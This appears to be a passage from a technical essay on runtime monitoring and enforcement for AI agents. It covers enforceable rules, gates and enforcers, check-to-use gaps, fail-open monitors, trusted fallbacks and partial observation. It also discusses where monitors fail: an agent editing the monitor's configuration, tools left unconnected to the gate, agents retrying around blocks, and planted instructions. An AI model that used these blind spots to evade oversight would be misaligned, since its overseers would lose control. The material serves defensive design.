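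3. The monitor has to stop a violating run after finitely many events, so some finite part of the run must already break the rule.

Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. R2, which requires a revocation sometime after every grant, has no bad prefixes. A halting monitor for R2 would have to refuse the first grant, since the agent might stop before the privilege is revoked.

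A halting monitor can still guarantee R2 by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "the agent never receives a privilege". Schneider notes that a stricter rule may forbid harmless runs. At the extreme, a monitor that never lets the agent start enforces every safety rule that an idle agent obeys.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by terminating the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program is terminated, so the wait continues past the limit. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, termination works, because a terminated program takes no more steps. R3's limit is in minutes, so termination does not enforce it. If a monitor terminates the agent at 10:01, the database access from 09:02 is still in force at 10:03, and the monitor may have stopped the only program that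 would have released it.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) judges monitors by two requirements. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that never lets the agent start is sound but not transparent.

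An edit automaton is a more powerful monitor that can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can appear to accept a series of actions while holding them back until the series turns out to be legal, and then release them together, much as a database handles a transaction. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it can enforce "a run that does anything eventually performs an audit" by holding back every action until the audit arrives.

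The rules this method can enforce are, with minor exceptions, the renewal properties, which an infinite run obeys if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes do. The short form of R2 qualifies because a single revocation covers all outstanding grants and so completes a legal prefix. The full form doesn't qualify, because an agent could receive privileges 1 and 2, give up 1, receive 3, give up 2, and so on forever. Every privilege ends, but at least one is always outstanding after the first grant, so the edit automaton would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close several resources.

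Even for the short form, the method is useless in practice, because the monitor would have to withhold database access until the agent had finished using it, and the agent cannot query the database without that access. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the consequences for agents that call tools. Suppose every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came. If the payment is irreversible and a gate must decide before it is made, either decision can be wrong. If the gate releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have been legal. Ray proves that transparent gates of this kind can enforce only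 safety properties, and only those whose good prefixes they can recognise with the memory they have. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not extend the set of properties it can enforce.

Holding back an action's effects until they have been checked is practical, however, when those effects are reversible. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and makes its file changes permanent only if the policy permits them. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because it has tracked the confidential data into the file. Since a network request cannot be undone once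 it has left the machine, a local proxy holds outgoing requests until the policy has cleared every action so far. When a command touches something Tether cannot trace, such as a background service or a database, Tether can only block the command at the boundary.

### Actions a monitor can only watch

Schneider's clock is one of many things a monitor can observe but not stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this distinction to the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it cannot. Clock ticks and equipment failures are only observable. For most monitors, administrative actions such as assigning a role to a user are also only observable.

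Basin and colleagues compare two rules, both safety properties. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by noting the failure and refusing logins until enough time has passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce this rule, because the violation is completed by a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. Basin and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of safety, in which every violating trace, even one that ends at the moment of violation, must have a bad prefix that does not end in an only-observable action, meaning one the monitor can see but not prevent.

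R3 has the same form as the delivery rule. If the agent is allowed to have privileges, the monitor must be able to revoke them itself to prevent a breach rather than only detect it.

A monitor's ability to insert an action is separate from its ability to suppress one. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of action, according to whether the monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or do neither. For example, a monitor might be able to stop an agent from decrypting a file but be unable to decrypt it. It can add a delay before a request but cannot remove a delay that has already occurred.

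### Acting before the deadline

Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), apply these ideas to MFOTL, the temporal logic with data values and time limits. The owner marks events as suppressable, causable or only observable, and the enforcer can then intervene at three moments:

- before a suppressable action, when it can refuse the action or cause others;
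- after an action it could not suppress, when it can respond by causing others;
- just before each tick of the clock, when it can cause an action even if no event has arrived.

The last of these makes deadlines enforceable. In the worked example, a user asks a company on day 10 to delete some data, and the rule allows 30 days. The enforcer stores the deletion as an obligation and checks it at every tick. By day 40 nobody has deleted the data, so the enforcer orders the deletion before day 41 begins.

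R3 works the same way with a clock that ticks every minute. The grant at 09:02 creates an obligation that expires at 10:02. If the agent gives up its access at 09:40, the obligation is met and the enforcer does nothing. Otherwise, the enforcer revokes the access at 10:02, before the next tick. Waiting until the last tick keeps the enforcer transparent, since it never interferes with an agent that would have met the deadline. The enforcer must be fast enough for the revocation to take effect within that tick.

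Many rules have the form "if A happens, B happens". Hublet, Lima and colleagues explain in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) that such a rule is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every MFOTL formula, so their tools accept a smaller class of formulas whose enforceability they can check by syntax alone.

To cause an "eventually", an enforcer also needs a finite deadline, because without one it could postpone the action forever. The tools therefore do not accept R2 merely because the enforcer can cause revocations. But enforcing R3 also guarantees R2, even though no monitor can ever reach a verdict on R2. A monitor has to allow for every possible continuation of the trace, whereas an enforcer can rule out the bad ones by revoking the privilege. This loses some transparency, because the enforcer also interferes with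 runs that obey R2. If an agent would give up its access after three hours, for example, the enforcer would still cut that access off after one. The loss is unavoidable in the 2024 model, for which Hublet and colleagues prove that only safety properties have transparent enforcers. Edit automata escape this limit only by holding actions back indefinitely, an ability that the 2025 paper calls unrealistic.

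Marking an event as causable also gives the enforcer authority to cause it. If the enforcer could cause approvals, it could enforce R1 by approving every change as soon as the agent requested it. The formula would always hold, even though nobody had reviewed the changes. To enforce R1 as its owner intends, the enforcer must be able to observe approvals but not cause them.

| Rule | What a monitor can detect | What it can enforce | Powers needed for enforcement |
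|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no change without approval of that change | Every unapproved change | The whole rule | See approvals; hold and refuse changes |
| R2: every privilege eventually ends | No violation, ever | Only a stricter rule with a deadline | Revoke privileges |
| R3: every privilege ends within 60 minutes | Every missed deadline, given a clock | The whole rule | Keep time; revoke privileges without waiting for an event |
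| R4: no edits to the monitor's configuration | Every edit, if the monitor survives it | The whole rule | Refuse edits, or deny the agent write access |

Detection alone is least reliable for R4, because the agent's first forbidden edit could switch off the monitor that should report it. Schneider treats every other guarantee as dependent on isolating the monitor from the program, and suggests preventing the program from writing to the monitor's state. An ordinary file permission can do this before any temporal rule applies.

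### A conditional guarantee for agents

Ferrando states a prevention result for gates that allow or block an agent's actions. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect of the pending action, and *L* the set of safe sequences. *L* contains the empty sequence and every initial part of each safe sequence. The result has four conditions.

1. Every effect passes through an installed decision boundary.
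2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks *x* against the effects that have actually been completed.
3. A mandatory gate, which the system always waits for, rejects every *x* that would make the sequence unsafe.
4. A rejection or a failure of the gate blocks the action, and the block works.

If all four hold, the sequence of completed effects is always safe. The proof is by induction. The empty sequence at the start is safe. Suppose the sequence is safe after some number of effects and the agent requests another action. If the gate blocks the action, the sequence doesn't change. If the gate releases it, the longer sequence is also safe, because the gate would otherwise have rejected the action.

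The proof is short because it assumes a good deal about the software around the agent, though nothing about the agent itself, which may be mistaken, manipulated or hostile. One condition is that every effect passes through a boundary, which fails if engineers forget to connect even a single tool to the gate. Ferrando's own implementation can hold a guarded tool call or a message to another agent until the gate returns a decision, but it can only observe retries, saved checkpoints and the status updates that another agent sends back. A gate can therefore stop an agent from delegating a task, but it cannot control how the other agent carries it out.

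The guarantee also extends only as far as *L*. A blocked agent usually tries something else, which may be harmful in a way that no rule covers. Ray compared 389 pairs of runs, one with a gate and one without, in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. The gate used a small language model to judge each action. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with it. With a different model as judge, the figures were 29 and 22. These gates did not satisfy Ferrando's conditions, since a language model can misjudge an action. But the results show that an owner cannot work out a gate's effect by replaying old logs and counting the actions it would have blocked. Ray also proves the general point that two systems can behave identically without a gate and differ once a gate blocks something.

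The result concerns only allowing and blocking, so it applies directly to R1 and R4. It does not cover R3, where the violation occurs because nobody acts.

### Attempts and completed effects

Suppose the gate refuses the agent's request to install update 18 at 09:20, a reviewer approves the update at 09:30, and the agent asks again at 09:35. The gate should now allow the installation, but whether it does depends on what its monitor counts.

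If the rule is "the agent never *requests* an unapproved change", the 09:20 request violated it, and the monitor's verdict stays "violated" from then on. A system that blocks on that verdict will refuse update 18 at 09:35 and every request after it. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. An owner may want this after a serious attempt, such as an attack on the monitor, but the refusals are not evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

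If the rule concerns completed changes, the refused request never enters the sequence *u*. The gate checks only whether the sequence would still be safe with the requested change added, so it refuses the request at 09:20 and allows the one at 09:35. A separate monitor can still record the 09:20 attempt as a violation. In Ferrando's controlled tests, a gate of this kind refused a report that contained a secret and afterwards allowed a public one.

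The seemingly easier solution of resetting the monitor after each refusal erases history that the rule depends on. After a reset at 09:20, the monitor would have no record that a reviewer had approved update 17 at 09:00, and would refuse it if the agent had to install it again. A reset can also make a gate too permissive. One of Ray's example rules forbids an assistant to send anything after its user has revoked access. If a reset deletes the record of the revocation, the gate will let the next message through.

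A gate for the full version of R1 also cannot require the verdict "satisfied" before allowing a change, because it would then block every change. It should block an action only if the action would produce a bad prefix, and allow it if the verdict would remain inconclusive.

### Checking and releasing in one step

The condition that decisions and effects happen one at a time is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a website runs on two servers and a rule says that at least one must be up. Two agents each ask to restart a different server. The gate checks both requests while both servers are running and finds each safe. If it releases them together, the website goes down. The log may record everything in the right order, but too late to prevent the outage.

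Security engineers call the general problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. For R1, someone could replace the file for update 17 after the gate has confirmed the approval but before the agent installs it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office and banking tasks for agents and judged that 56 could contain such a gap. Combining the check and the action into one tool call cut the average gap in a messaging environment from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, mainly because the language model no longer had to run between the two steps. This gives an attacker much less time but does not rule out an attack.

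Closing this gap requires making the check part of the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a database with 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, forcing another program to change the data at the worst moment. With a separate check before the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When the database evaluated the condition and made the change in one indivisible step, none of 3,520 decisions led to an unsafe write. Because the experimenters forced these races, the 45.5% does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

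The condition a guard checks also matters. One guard blocked a write if the record's version number had changed since the agent read it. This was safe, but it also blocked 80% of the writes where the intervening change was harmless, such as a new audit entry. A guard that checked the facts that made the action safe, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation, blocked none of those writes. But it checked only the facts its designers had listed, and it missed all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues added from outside that list.

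The version guard had another weakness when it took the expected version number from the agent's request. Language models sometimes wrote a number other than the one they had seen, and if that number matched the record's current version, the guard let an unsafe write through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions in the main replay, and in none when the guard used the number the system had recorded.

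### When the monitor does not answer

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to return a verdict. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets the action proceed, while one that fails closed blocks it. Ferrando's guarantee requires failing closed, because failing open releases unchecked actions. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to overload the monitor. A verdict that arrives after the gate releases an action can prompt a response but cannot prevent that action.

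If the system fails closed, the agent can't act while its monitor is down. That may be acceptable for changes to production, but it can be dangerous if the monitor fails when the agent is halfway through a repair, so the owner needs a fallback for that case. The owner can also set different rules for different actions, for instance by letting the agent read logs but not change permissions when the monitor doesn't respond.

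Blocking is not a safe default for R3. If the enforcer crashes at 09:30, the access stays in force past the deadline without anyone doing anything wrong. The equivalent of failing closed is a privilege that expires unless somebody renews it. If the service that issues database access sets a 60-minute expiry when it grants access, the access ends at 10:02 whether or not the enforcer is running. That service then controls revocation, and the monitor checks the service.

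### When a report is enough

Detection is sufficient if somebody can respond before the violation does serious harm. This is often possible with a breach of R3, because an overdue privilege creates a risk before it causes any damage. If a monitor raises the alarm at 10:03 and an administrator revokes the access at 10:10, the agent had it for eight minutes too long, and the database's log should show whether the agent used it in that time. An owner who cannot let the monitor revoke access can set the alarm earlier. For example, a monitor that reports every privilege still outstanding after 50 minutes leaves a person ten minutes to prevent a breach of R3.

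The monitor also can only report events it does not control, such as an administrator manually granting the agent a role. It cannot undo the grant, but it can block the actions the new role would allow.

Detection comes too late when the action itself is the harm and nobody can reverse it, as when an agent publishes a secret or pays a stranger. Even if Anthropic had noticed the false homicide tip in Philadelphia within a minute instead of 72 days, the form would already have reached the police site. An early alarm could have prompted an immediate warning to the police, but only a gate before the "submit" button could have kept the tip from being sent.

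Some harm is reversible in principle but hard to notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents whose forbidden actions silently corrupted the data they were using and kept them from completing the task. Small programs that checked each action against the database before it ran improved both compliance and task success, because they blocked the actions that would have corrupted the data. A monitor that reported the violation afterwards would have left someone to find and repair the damage, and the agent might meanwhile have taken many more steps based on the corrupted data.

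## What takes over when the monitor stops the agent?

Blocking an action is safe only if the system can safely stay as it is. Suppose the operations agent is moving a database to a new server. It has stopped the website from writing to the old copy, and the gate then blocks the command that would connect the website to the new one. The agent has broken no rule, but customers can't place orders until somebody finishes the move or reverses it. Aircraft engineers met this problem long ago, because an aircraft keeps moving after a monitor blocks its next command.

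### A trusted fallback

A common solution is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback. The untrusted controller does the ordinary work and may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The fallback is usually much simpler and only has to keep the system safe. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch gives control to the fallback when the monitor signals it to.

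Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can change the untrusted controller without repeating the safety verification. That would suit an agent whose supplier keeps replacing its model. They also warn that the architecture should add to an owner's confidence in the main controller, not substitute for that confidence.

### When the switch must act

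The switch has to act while the fallback can still keep the system within its limits from then on. The states where this is possible form the recoverable set, which is usually smaller than the set of states that break no rule yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Its emergency brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and they take effect 0.5 s after the switch acts. With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and delay *t*, the car needs a distance of

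*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m.

The switch must therefore act at least 50 m from the wall. At 40 m/s, that distance is 180 m because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A monitor that checks only the rule "the car never hits the wall" would miss this moment. At 45 m its verdict is still inconclusive because the formula doesn't describe the brakes. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) observe in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that by the time a monitor detects a coming violation, recovery may already be impossible. They therefore combine an LTL3 monitor with a model of the system and a fallback.

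The basic algorithm predicts the state each proposed command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through; otherwise the fallback acts. As long as the predictions are right, a system that starts in the recoverable set stays in it.

When engineers are less certain of the fallback, the untrusted controller has less freedom. If they can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, the switch has to act at 60 m instead of 50 m. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this loss of freedom for mobile robots by working out the safe region during operation, for the current situation, and by choosing among several fallbacks.

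Abate and colleagues let the untrusted controller leave the region that the fallback covers only if it first proposes a route back. The system simulates and stores that route. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the stored route and the fallback takes over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace advance verification, even for the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands.

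### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. In this case, the pilot is the untrusted controller. According to the U.S. Air Force, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

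In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Magazine reports that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate. Incapacitated pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and other pilots found them annoying because they came too early.

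Auto GCAS has three design rules, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, which puts the system's purpose last, was critical to its acceptance. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

That last condition is the opposite of the fail-closed gate that Ferrando's guarantee requires. The safe response to a broken monitor depends on what the fallback does. Blocking an action leaves the world as it is, but a recovery that relies on faulty navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

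To keep the system from interfering, the designers measured when pilots would pull up on their own. They defined zero as the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground, and found that pilots wanted to act at least about 1.5 seconds before it. An automatic recovery later than that is not a nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have reacted. According to Air Force Magazine, the designers set the system to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before zero.

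The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave at a conference. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) included the count in a December report that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The figure may be old, because the same totals appear on Lockheed Martin's product page, *Auto GCAS*, parts of which date from before mid-2019. It also comes from the company that sells the system and leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The Arizona case is still strong evidence that the system works.

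Public evidence on nuisance activations is more limited. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a test squadron pilot who reported three in 1,000 flying hours. The same pilot mentioned a recovery during a strafing run, which the squadron attributed to rising terrain. During a study of the system, another pilot had predicted that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The squadron's experience suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for test pilots.

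### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, sets out this kind of design for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is a standards organisation, and the document covers aircraft with components that have not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, such as machine-learning software. Four other components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The main requirements on the designer are these:

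- Work out where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and where the recovery function can deal with it, and use the system only where the two overlap.
- Quantify every delay, from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.
- Set the monitor's trigger far enough inside the outer safety limit for recovery to succeed. For the car, the limit is the wall and the trigger is at 50 m.
- Ensure that the system detects and handles failures of its own assurance components.

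The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth. It advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design of the untrusted component.

One aim of the 2021 edition is to let designers upgrade the untrusted component after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. The owner of a frequently updated agent wants something similar, but must first show that the recovery function works wherever the agent operates. This is much harder to show for an agent with a web browser and a company credit card than for a drone in a defined airspace.

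### Shields

A shield is a program that restricts or corrects an agent's actions so that they obey a rule. Engineers generate it automatically from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) solve a game to generate shields for safety properties written in temporal logic.

1. Turn the rule into an automaton and combine it with the model of the environment.
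2. Treat the result as a game in which the environment moves and the agent responds. The agent loses if play ever reaches a state that breaks the rule.
3. Delete the losing states. Then delete every state from which the environment can force play into a deleted one, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, allow every action that is certain to keep play among the remaining states.

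The remaining states are the game's version of the recoverable set. The shield can provide a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In both cases it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation.

For example, suppose a website needs at least one running server. Updating a server takes it offline for a few minutes, and under the model, at most one other server can crash during an update. With two servers running, an update leaves one, so a gate that checks only the immediate result would allow it. A shield would block the update because the remaining server could crash. With three servers running, the shield would allow it.

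The guarantee holds only if the real environment stays within the model. If two servers share a power supply and fail together, the website can go down even though the shield worked exactly as designed. The braking calculation has the same weakness. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², a car that switches to its fallback at 50 m still hits the wall at about 14 m/s. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* takes the alternative route of learning the model from the agent's experience, and *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) concedes that such a shield cannot enforce absolute safety. (Even an accurate model can become outdated, which is a separate problem.)

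### Fallbacks for software agents

Auto GCAS can rely on one well-tested manoeuvre, known flight physics and a map of the ground. Software agents act in more varied environments, so their owners need to prepare a fallback for each kind of task.

For the database move, the simplest option is a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) and a tested script that restores it. If the gate blocks the agent halfway, the script reconnects the website to the old database. This works until the agent deletes the old database or the new one records orders that the old one lacks. The gate should therefore check those steps especially carefully, because they are equivalent to passing the 50 m mark.

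*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which may be only partly recoverable. If an agent makes a payment and then restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it may pay again because the restored context has no record of the payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists such duplicates and the return of authority the agent has already used up as recovery failures. In the earlier trace, the agent received database access at 09:02 and lost it at 10:40. If an operator restored the full 09:30 checkpoint at 11:00, the agent could regain that access. Owners should therefore keep permissions, approvals and the monitor's own history out of the agent's checkpoints.

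When nobody can restore an earlier state, a compensating action may offset a step's effects. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the database version, the saga, in 1987. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes it. If the job fails, the system runs those operations in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents and identifies rollback as the area where current production systems fall furthest short of its design. If several agents have changed the same system, undoing one agent's work can also require coordination with the others.

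Recent systems differ in how they find the undo step. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the workflow. STRATUS (Chen et al., 2026) keeps a stack of executed actions, and an undo agent reverses them if a severity score calls for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM also depends on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, and the model may invent them. *POLAR* (2026) objects that SagaLLM and STRATUS let people audit the recovery path only after execution. Its method scores an action's reversibility beforehand and shows the likely side effects.

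Both objections seem right. An undo step that a language model improvises after a failure is not a trusted fallback in the Simplex sense. It could become one if the system tested it on a copy before allowing the original action, much as Mehmood and colleagues check their unverified controllers. Few systems are close to doing this. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism.

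The remaining option is to hand over to a person. F3269 allows a human to serve as the recovery function, but the person's reaction time counts toward the delay. If a driver needs five seconds to take over the car, the switch must act at 140 m. An administrator may need an hour, so the system must be able to wait safely that long. In the database example, the script should reconnect the old copy first and call the administrator second. The agent should then stay suspended until the administrator releases it. Hobbs and colleagues call such a fallback "latched". Latching also stops the agent from repeatedly trying to get around a block.

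### Actions with no way back

Some actions immediately take the system out of the recoverable set, no matter how good the fallback is. The table compares a reversible action with four that are at best partly reversible.

| Action | Possible response afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change a configuration file | Restore the saved version | Effects from the time the change was live |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
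| Pay a stranger | Request a refund | The recipient keeps the money |
| Disclose a password | Replace the password | Anything an intruder did or copied first |
| Disclose customer records | Ask for their deletion | Copies, and what people remember |

For the last four, the gate has to check the action before it happens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires the policy to explicitly authorise the non-compensable ones. An owner can also delay an action so that it can still be cancelled. For example, a mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, though this helps only if a person or program checks them before they leave.

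A fixed list of irreversible actions is not quite enough, because reversibility also depends on the state of the system. A deleted database can be restored if last night's backup works, but not if the backup failed without anyone noticing. The gate should therefore require a recent, successful test restore as well as an approval before allowing the deletion.

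## What must the monitor be able to see?

A gate that allows a database to be deleted only after a recent test restore depends on an event from the backup system. If that event never reaches the monitor, the gate blocks every deletion. If it arrives without the database's name, the gate may allow a deletion because some other database has a good backup. The guarantees described so far assume that the monitor receives every event its rule mentions, but real monitors receive only some events, in simplified form and sometimes late.

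### Histories that look the same

Ferrando states exactly what the selection must preserve. For a history *h*, let obs(*h*) be the record that reaches the monitor and *b*(*h*) the correct answer, such as "allow" or "block". A monitor that always answers correctly exists if and only if all possible histories *h* and *h*′ meet this condition:

if obs(*h*) = obs(*h*′), then *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h*′).

A monitor computes its answer from the record alone, so it must give the same answer for any two histories with the same record. If their correct answers differ, it is wrong about at least one of them. Conversely, if the condition holds, all histories that produce a given record have the same correct answer, and we can define a monitor that gives that answer.

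R1 forbids production changes without an earlier approval. Suppose its monitor receives records of approvals and installations without update numbers. In one history, a reviewer approves update 17 and the agent installs it. In another, the reviewer approves update 17 but the agent installs update 18. The monitor receives both histories as "approval, installation", but R1 allows only the first. No monitor that works from this record can enforce R1 exactly, even with a better algorithm or a language model. The gate could refuse both installations, which is safe but stops legitimate work.

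Because the condition covers only *possible* histories, facts about the deployment can make up for missing detail in the record. For example, if every run handles exactly one update, the numbers are unnecessary. The record can also leave out sensitive data. The monitor does not need a reviewer's credentials if a trusted component checks them and passes on only "approved".

Filtering out events can change whether a rule is satisfied. For example, a rule might require an approval among the last six events. If the agent runs eight diagnostic commands after the approval, and a filter drops diagnostics to save work, the stale approval still counts as recent. An owner who changes a filter therefore has to check again that it doesn't alter the rule's result.

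### Two monitors with partial views

Ferrando ran a controlled experiment on views that fail the condition. A script that used no language model repaired a system and sent out reports in seven sequences. Six of the 34 requests in these sequences were unsafe under the experiment's rules.

One monitor checked order and timing. Before a repair, it required an approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three. It also rejected any report that the application had labelled secret, but it never received a report's text or destination. The other monitor received only those two fields, and it rejected unlisted destinations and any text containing a particular secret-key marker.

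| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | All |
| Timing monitor | 2 of 6 | A report to an unlisted destination; a secret report with a wrong "harmless" label |
| Report monitor | 2 of 6 | A repair without approval; a repair with a stale approval |
| Both | 0 of 6 | None |

No combination blocked a safe request. Each monitor did its own job correctly and missed only what its view left out.

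In a further test, approvals happened in the local agent framework, while reports were sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call external tools. Six of the eight report requests were unsafe. When the monitors received events from both sources, separated by incident, they classified all eight requests correctly. When Ferrando removed the information identifying each incident, an approval for incident A let through a report on incident B. When the timing monitor received only the MCP events, it received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. These are small, hand-made cases, so the counts illustrate how such errors arise but don't measure how often they occur.

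### Turning actions into events

An agent makes a change by running a shell command, writing to a file or calling a cloud provider's interface, and software has to translate that action into the event "change". Engineers call this translation instrumentation. Hublet, Basin and colleagues, in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, separate the component that translates actions from the component that applies the rule, because either can fail while the other works.

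Their opening example is the 2022 breach of the telecommunications company Optus, in which an intruder stole the personal data of roughly a third of Australia's population. Optus had an access control mechanism, but because of a coding error, an old internet-facing interface never invoked it. A perfect rule and a perfect monitor would not have helped, because accesses through that interface never produced events for the monitor to check.

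The paper requires the translation to be sound and transparent. The translation is sound if the rule component has cleared every event that corresponds to one of the agent's completed actions. It is transparent if it reports only events that the actions justify, and lets an action through unchanged whenever the rule component clears its events. Hublet and colleagues prove that the whole system obeys the rule if the translation is sound and the rule component is correct. They also prove that no weaker requirement on the translation would be enough for every rule.

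Perfect translation is hard when an agent has a shell, because it can then change a server in countless ways. For many rules, an approximation is enough if its errors can't hide a violation. Extra "change" events and missing "approved" events can't hide a violation of R1, so the owner can count every doubtful command as a change and no doubtful message as an approval. This causes unnecessary blocks but no missed violations.

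An enforcer also needs the reverse translation, from events to actions. When it orders "revoke" to meet R3's 60-minute deadline, the software must perform an action that ends the access. The paper's audit checklist includes a test of whether the action that carries out an order registers as the event the enforcer ordered.

### Inferring what the record leaves out

A monitor can sometimes infer an event that was never reported to it. Suppose an agent can create an account on a server whose log does not record account creation. If a nightly audit lists all accounts, the monitor can infer the event by the next morning. If the new account leaves no visible trace, the monitor cannot distinguish the run from a clean one. If the only visible sign is the first login, and a login is certain to happen someday, the monitor will eventually detect the account, but nobody can say how long that will take.

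Bollig studies such cases under the name diagnosability. A system is diagnosable with delay *D* if, within *D* steps of any hidden event, an observer can be certain that it occurred. This fails exactly when two runs produce the same visible record, but the hidden event occurred *D* steps ago in one and has not occurred in the other. This is Ferrando's condition with a delay added. For a finite-state model of the system, an algorithm can search for such a pair in time polynomial in the size of the model and in *D*.

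A log that keeps an empty entry for each event it may not disclose is more useful than one that drops the event, because the empty entry can reveal an error. In one of Bollig's examples, every normal step shows the same signal and the hidden error occurs in a step that shows nothing, so an observer who counts steps notices the gap.

Partial observation also changes which rules are monitorable. A rule is monitorable only if every visible record has some visible continuation that settles the answer for all the runs that fit it. Hiding events can make a simple rule unmonitorable. R4 forbids edits to the monitor's configuration, but if those edits never appear in the record and affect nothing that does, the monitor can never reach a verdict of "violated". Knowledge of the system can make a rule monitorable even when the relevant events are hidden. Bollig describes a system that always ends up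 either in a recovery mode, which it enters only after a hidden error, or in a safe mode, which rules out errors. The modes are visible, so a monitor can decide whether an error occurred without observing the error itself.

Bollig shows that when several observers each hold part of the record, a system can ensure that at least one of them detects each fault, yet leave all of them unable to confirm that no fault has occurred. A single observer that can do one of these can always do the other.

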